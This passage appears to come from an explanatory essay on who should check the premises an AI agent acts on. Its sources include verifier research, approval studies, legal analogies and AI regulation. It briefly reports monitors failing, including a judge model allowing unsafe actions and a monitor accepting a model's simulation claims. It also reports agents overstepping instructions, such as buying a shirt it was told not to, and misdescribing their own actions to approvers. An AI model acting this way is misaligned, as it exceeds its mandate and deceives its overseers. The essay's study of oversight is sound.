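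| Checker | Access to the fact | Independence | Incentive | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | What it has read and can look up | None | Training mostly rewards finishing the task | None of its own |
| A second model | Whatever the operator lets it inspect | Partial | Depends on its training | None of its own |
| The operator | Its own systems and records | Good, if the gate is outside the model | Strong for its own losses, weaker for other people's | Usually the first party to face a claim |
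| The receiving service | The current state of what it hosts | Good | Weak if it earns money from the action | Often limited by its terms |
| An outside attester | The facts it holds | Good | Depends on who pays it | Seldom settled in advance |
| The user | Their own wishes, but few technical facts | Good, unless the agent writes the question | Strong, but attention runs out | Often left with the loss |
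| An auditor or regulator | Records, usually after the event | Good | Reputation or public duty | Little |

If an operator lets a model check an agent's premises, some person or company still bears the loss from a mistake, because neither the model nor the agent can cover it. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026), existing US law does not allow anyone to hold an agent legally responsible.

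### The agent and a second model

Self-checking is convenient because the agent already has the task, the evidence and its own reasoning. *Verify Before You Commit* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a self-checking method called SAVER. A model writes four chains of reasoning under different instructions, such as starting from the evidence or from assumptions, and software picks two that differ in structure. The model then audits both for six kinds of flaw, including missing assumptions and overgeneralisation, and rewrites only the faulty steps. It can repeat the audit up to ten times before committing to an answer.

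In one example, the model gave an arena's capacity as 3,700 because that seemed plausible for an arena of its kind. The audit flagged the number as an unjustified inference, and the model replaced it with a figure it could cite.

On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several documents, 24.9% of ordinary step-by-step reasoning chains had no detected flaw. SAVER raised this to 81.4%, but Yuan and colleagues counted the flaws with the same auditing protocol that SAVER uses to remove them, which favours SAVER. The answers didn't improve, with 43.7% exactly right under the full method and 43.8% without the audit. The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, so larger ones might gain more.

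An audit like this could help the cost-cutting agent. "Unused" is an overgeneralisation from two quiet weeks, and an agent that noticed this could ask for data from a longer period. But an audit can't find a monthly connection in figures that don't include one.

A second model can look for more evidence. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, using 36 command-line tasks. An agent had attempted each task five times, with some successes and some failures, and a verifier had to rank the attempts. A verifier that only read and scored the records put a successful attempt first on 24 tasks. A verifier that used the same underlying model but gathered evidence did so on 30, counting ties for first place. The verifier that only read the records gave 77% of the attempts a score between 0.45 and 0.55, so tiny differences often decided its ranking.

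The evidence-gathering verifier divides its work between separate copies of the model. One copy lists the agent's claims before any check runs. Another writes the conditions for success from the task description, without seeing the agent's account, so the agent can't narrow the goal to what it managed to do. Other copies choose a check for each condition, run it on the files the agent left behind, and review the result. Ordinary software then computes the verdict, counting a check that crashes as no evidence.

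In two of its six misses, the verifier trusted a state that the agent itself had produced. For the server, this would mean using an inventory the agent had just edited to confirm that nothing depends on the server. In two other misses, the verifier read the task too literally and rejected the only successful attempt. In the last two, it couldn't run the decisive check.

When Sun and colleagues attached this verifier to a working agent, the agent completed 73 of 87 command-line tasks, up from 63. Their additions made the agent roughly ten times slower. That delay could be acceptable before deleting a database but not before every file edit.

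Models can also share mistakes. Yuan and colleagues point out that several chains of reasoning from one model often rest on the same hidden assumption, so a majority vote may only confirm it. The GPT-5.4 judge allowed most of the unsafe actions even though it voted five times on each one. When Anthropic's monitor could read Mythos 5's reasoning, it accepted the model's talk of a simulation.

A checker that runs on the same model as the agent can still catch the agent's mistakes if it uses a different method. On one mathematics problem in the tests by Sun and colleagues, the agent's first answer was wrong by about one quadrillionth, too little for a numerical calculation to detect. The agent had given the same wrong answer when it worked without the verifier. The verifier, which ran on the same model, found the error by mathematical analysis, and the agent corrected it. An operator who can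 make only one improvement should probably give the checker a new source of facts before switching it to a different model.

### The operator and the companies around it

The operator can connect a gate to its own databases, and it loses money when its payments fail. But it has no power to check beyond its own boundary. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. If one organisation governs every agent, it can impose any check it likes. If several organisations share a platform, they need to agree on the rules. On the open internet, there may be no common authority, and many controls depend on public infrastructure that no single operator runs.

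An operator can also share its agent's false belief, as Anthropic did when it thought its test machines were offline. Outsiders have trouble telling whether an operator checks anything. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Of these, 37 clearly described monitoring records, but only four clearly described an independent validator. Two clearly explained how to repair a mistake, and one explained how an affected person could contest an action. Shi and DiFranzo chose the documents for their technical detail, and companies may have checks they don't disclose, so these figures don't show how common the checks are.

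The service that receives an action can stop it however the request arrived, but may not know what the user wanted. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The shop has a record of an order from the user's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the task.

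The shop had received a valid token, perhaps one the user approved weeks earlier, but only the agent's provider had the restriction. Similarly, a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

Luitel proposes that the provider translate the user's request into limits that other companies' software can read, such as "search for 15 minutes, no purchase". The user approves these limits before the agent starts, and the provider signs them. Each of the agent's requests then carries a random task reference, and the shop compares the purchase with the limits at checkout. This gives the limits to the party that can refuse the sale. But the shop would have to turn away a paying customer, so the scheme would work better if a shop that ignored the limits had to refund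 the purchase.

An outside attester doesn't usually gain when the agent finishes its task, but somebody pays for the attester's statements. A certifying body funded by suppliers' fees has a reason to be lenient, and a company that pays for its own attestations may prefer a fast answer to a careful one. A signature identifies who made a false statement, but it doesn't establish whether they owe anyone compensation.

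### What people approve

Only the user can settle some premises, such as whether "the old servers" includes the one the sales team uses for demonstrations. Asking the user is the best way to check these. Asking is much weaker as a general safeguard, because it works only if the user reads the question and can answer it.

Direct measurements of how often people approve agents' requests without reading them are hard to find. The closest figure in this field comes from Anthropic's paid testers, who rejected only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Some of them may have read a command carefully and missed the danger, so the figure doesn't separate inattention from lack of knowledge. Bhatia and Neuman base their own warning on research showing that people do not reliably follow browser security warnings. Shi and DiFranzo cite an experiment in which people accepted an AI's recommendation when checking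 it took more effort than relying on it.

Shi and DiFranzo conclude that constant requests for approval can produce superficial consent. They would have an agent ask only when an action is hard to reverse, rests on uncertain information, or affects someone other than the person who delegated the task. The request must also arrive before the action, because asking about a payment after it has gone out only informs the person that it happened.

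The wording of a request also affects whether an approver catches an attack. In tests reported in *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026), language models acting as approvers caught 98% of attacks when trusted software wrote the request and 30% when the agent described its own action.

In the server case, the question would probably have gone to the wrong person, the employee who asked for savings. She would have read that `srv-204` had been quiet for 14 days and approved. A trustworthy display of the same figures wouldn't have helped her. The payments team would have objected, but software could have sent them the question only if someone had recorded their connection to the server.

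### Officers, magistrates and defendants

US criminal procedure separates the person who wants to act from the person who reviews the grounds for acting. Police generally need a warrant to search a home. An officer swears to facts in a written affidavit, and a magistrate decides whether they amount to probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to expect evidence of a crime there. Someone pursuing a suspect is badly placed to judge whether the evidence is good enough, even if they are honest and know far more about the case than the magistrate.

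An agent that has planned a shutdown is like a police officer seeking a warrant, and a gate can act as the magistrate. A magistrate usually hears only from the police and doesn't investigate, so a convincing false affidavit can lead to a warrant. A judge model that reads only the agent's account can likewise approve a shutdown based on false premises.

The US Supreme Court provided a partial remedy in *Franks v. Delaware* (1978). Officers had sworn that they spoke to two people at Jerome Franks's workplace about the clothes he usually wore. His lawyer offered to prove that those officers had never interviewed them. The court held that a defendant may contest an affidavit in stages:

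1. The defendant makes a substantial preliminary showing that the affidavit contains a false statement, which the officer made knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth.
2. The court sets that statement aside. If the rest still amounts to probable cause, the challenge fails.
3. Otherwise the defendant gets a hearing. If he proves his claim there, the court voids the warrant and excludes the evidence that the search produced.

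The second stage resembles Zhang and colleagues' test for a premise, because in both a falsehood matters only if the decision depended on it. The court is slightly more lenient, since it deletes the statement, while their test supposes that the proposition is false. Deleting "the server is unused" leaves open whether the server is in use, which should already be enough to stop a shutdown.

The rule would be too forgiving for agents in another way. An officer's honest or merely careless mistake doesn't void a warrant, because the court wanted to deter lying and recklessness, but a company wants to prevent the outage whatever caused the mistake. A *Franks* challenge also comes only after the search, while the payments team would rather object before the server stops.

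Companies could still copy the right to contest a decision. A decision record like He and Yu's serves the same purpose as an affidavit if the people harmed by the decision can read it and someone has to answer them. Otherwise, the payments team has an outage and a ticket number but no way to contest the decision.

Auditors and regulators also check premises after the agent has acted, but they can compare records from several companies and have no stake in whether the agent finishes its task. They are most useful for checking premises that many decisions share, such as whether a dependency database is complete. An auditor who finds a gap in that database can prevent many later mistakes, though not the first failed payment.

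### Passing a score to another company

Suppose the company's agent is 93% confident that a machine at a supplier is no longer in use, and asks the supplier's agent to switch it off. The request can carry a signed permission, and the supplier can verify that. The 93% is harder to use. Bhatia and Neuman describe three options for whoever receives such a score, which they discuss as an estimate of whether an action matches the user's intent:

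- **Trust the number.** The supplier then accepts a judgement that another company made under its own standards.
- **Redo the work.** This is expensive, and often impossible because the supplier never saw the original request.
- **Demand the evidence.** The first company may then have to hand over private conversations and internal records.

Bhatia and Neuman argue that a score sent without evidence is worse than no score if the recipient trusts it, because a recipient with no score at least knows it has to judge for itself. They would require the sender either to attach a cryptographic summary of the evidence or to leave out the score. Nobody yet knows how to make a summary that protects the sender's secrets and still gives the recipient useful information, and Bhatia and Neuman suspect that it may be impossible in principle.

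The dilemma is most severe for a user's intent, where the evidence is the private conversation. For an ordinary fact, the supplier can often consult a source both companies accept instead. The supplier doesn't need to know how the agent arrived at 93% if its own monitoring shows when something last connected to the machine. Companies should therefore pass on the premise itself, such as "nothing has used this machine since August", and let the recipient check it.

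### Who owes the deposit

A correct check can still leave somebody with a loss. In an example from Bhatia and Neuman, a user's agent has permission to pay a holding deposit up to a set limit and to send the documents that a rental application requires. The agent pays first, which is normal practice because the deposit takes the flat off the market and the checks on the tenant come afterwards. The letting agency then demands excessive personal data, a monitor stops the demand, and the user forfeits the deposit.

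An outdated permission or a malicious prompt causes the agency's agent to ask for too much. When the monitor ends the process, the user loses both the flat and the deposit, and receives only a generic error message.

Bhatia and Neuman want software to specify a remedy when it issues a permission. They borrow from Sagas, a database technique from 1987 that pairs each step of a long process with an action to undo it. A token that lets an agent reserve money would also include an instruction to release the money if a later step failed. The instruction has to be in the token because the agency's agent never receives the user's original plan.

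This can cancel a pending charge but not recover a forfeited deposit, so they would still leave the choice to the user for such losses. They also worry that easy remedies would tempt developers to let agents guess more often, though they haven't measured whether this would happen. To discourage it, they propose a lasting mark on an agent's record whenever somebody has to undo its work. They leave open who must carry out a remedy when one company's agent caused the failure and another's issued the token.

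In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) offers a principle that could settle this. In her example, an agent with a $5,000 holiday budget books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. The user authorised the spending, and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered. No current rule determines who bears the loss. It could fall on the user for being vague, the agent's provider for a misreading, an airline that bargained the agent into a poorer deal, the site that ranked the search results, or the payment company.

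She suggests deciding in advance, for example by asking which party can prevent the harm most cheaply. When the card industry introduced chips, it similarly made the party that hadn't adopted them bear certain losses from counterfeit cards, which was a powerful reason to upgrade.

Under this principle, the letting agency should bear the loss in the case of the flat, because it could have listed the documents it needed before taking any money, and only the agency controls its own agent. If the demand had been legitimate and the monitor had blocked it by mistake, the company that runs the monitor should pay. An agency that writes its own terms will probably put the loss on someone else. Wagman expects private standards to be weak on liability because every company involved would likewise prefer to avoid the loss.

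An agent's platform can also have a conflict of interest. OpenAI takes no share of purchases made through its new ChatGPT Wallet, but Wagman notes that this could change. A platform that earned money from merchants would have a conflict that its users couldn't see, which would make it a poor checker of the claim "this is the best offer."

### Article 12 and S. 5051

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and critical infrastructure, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people recognise risks and substantial changes, and monitor the system in use. For certain systems that identify people at a distance, the article also lists details the records must include, such as the period of use and the database searched.

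As adopted in 2024, the Act was to start applying to most high-risk systems on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying that date until December 2, 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as hiring, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. A company should confirm the date in the text in force before relying on either timetable.

Article 12 requires records of events but doesn't require an agent's premises to be true, so a log that listed the quiet usage figures and the shutdown could satisfy it even though the conclusion was false. Article 26 comes closer to covering premises, because it requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to ensure that the input data under its control is relevant and sufficiently representative. Two weeks of figures are arguably unrepresentative of a server that runs a monthly job. But an ordinary cost-cutting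 agent probably isn't a high-risk system, so neither article would apply to it.

In the United States, the nearest equivalent is a bill, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, S. 5051 (U.S. Senate, 2026). Senator Mark Warner introduced it on July 21, 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, where it is pending, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

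The bill would let consumers appoint agents to act for them on large online platforms. Providers of these agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission, keep real-time auditable records, follow the user's instructions, avoid foreseeable harm and act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. If a recognised body certified a provider, regulators would presume that it complied unless someone showed otherwise, so the quality of the certifiers would be important.

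The duty of care could indirectly require an agent to check its premises. A prudent person who had to cancel one of two similar bookings would find out which one the customer meant, so a provider whose agent guessed might breach the duty. But the duty requires only care, so a provider could still comply if its agent checked everything a prudent person would check and was wrong anyway.

The bill also doesn't resolve the holiday and shirt cases. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, it doesn't allocate losses from agents' errors or determine when an agent can legally bind its user. Luitel adds that it doesn't expressly require a chain of evidence across the different companies' systems. NIST's first project on agent identity won't supply one soon either, because it covers agents inside organisations and leaves those from untrusted outside sources for later.

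### Dividing up the unused server

"This server is unused" is really several premises, and different parties are best placed to check them.

| Premise | Who should check it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing has connected for 45 days | The company's gate, using network monitoring | The agent doesn't choose the period or report the result |
| No listed system depends on the server | The company's gate, inside the write that marks it as stopped | The list can't change between the check and the write |
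| Nothing is connected at the moment of shutdown | The cloud provider | It carries out the action and can see the machine |
| Nothing will need the server later | Its owner and any team that has used it, including payments | They know about monthly and yearly jobs, and an outage would hurt them |
| The dependency list is complete | Internal auditors, every quarter | Many decisions rely on it, and its maintainers would be checking their own work |
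| The saving justifies the remaining risk | A manager responsible for both costs and payments | Someone rewarded only for savings has a reason to approve |

The agent can still help by stating how far back its figures go and what it hasn't checked. A second model would be worth using if it searched for new evidence. For instance, it might find the server's address in the payment system's configuration, which wouldn't show up in the usage figures or the dependency list.

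The owner's answer is the hardest to get, because the inventory may list no owner and the right team may not reply. Silence shouldn't count as approval. The company can leave the server running past the end of the month for at most another $300 in rent, and the monitoring system will then record the payment system's connection.
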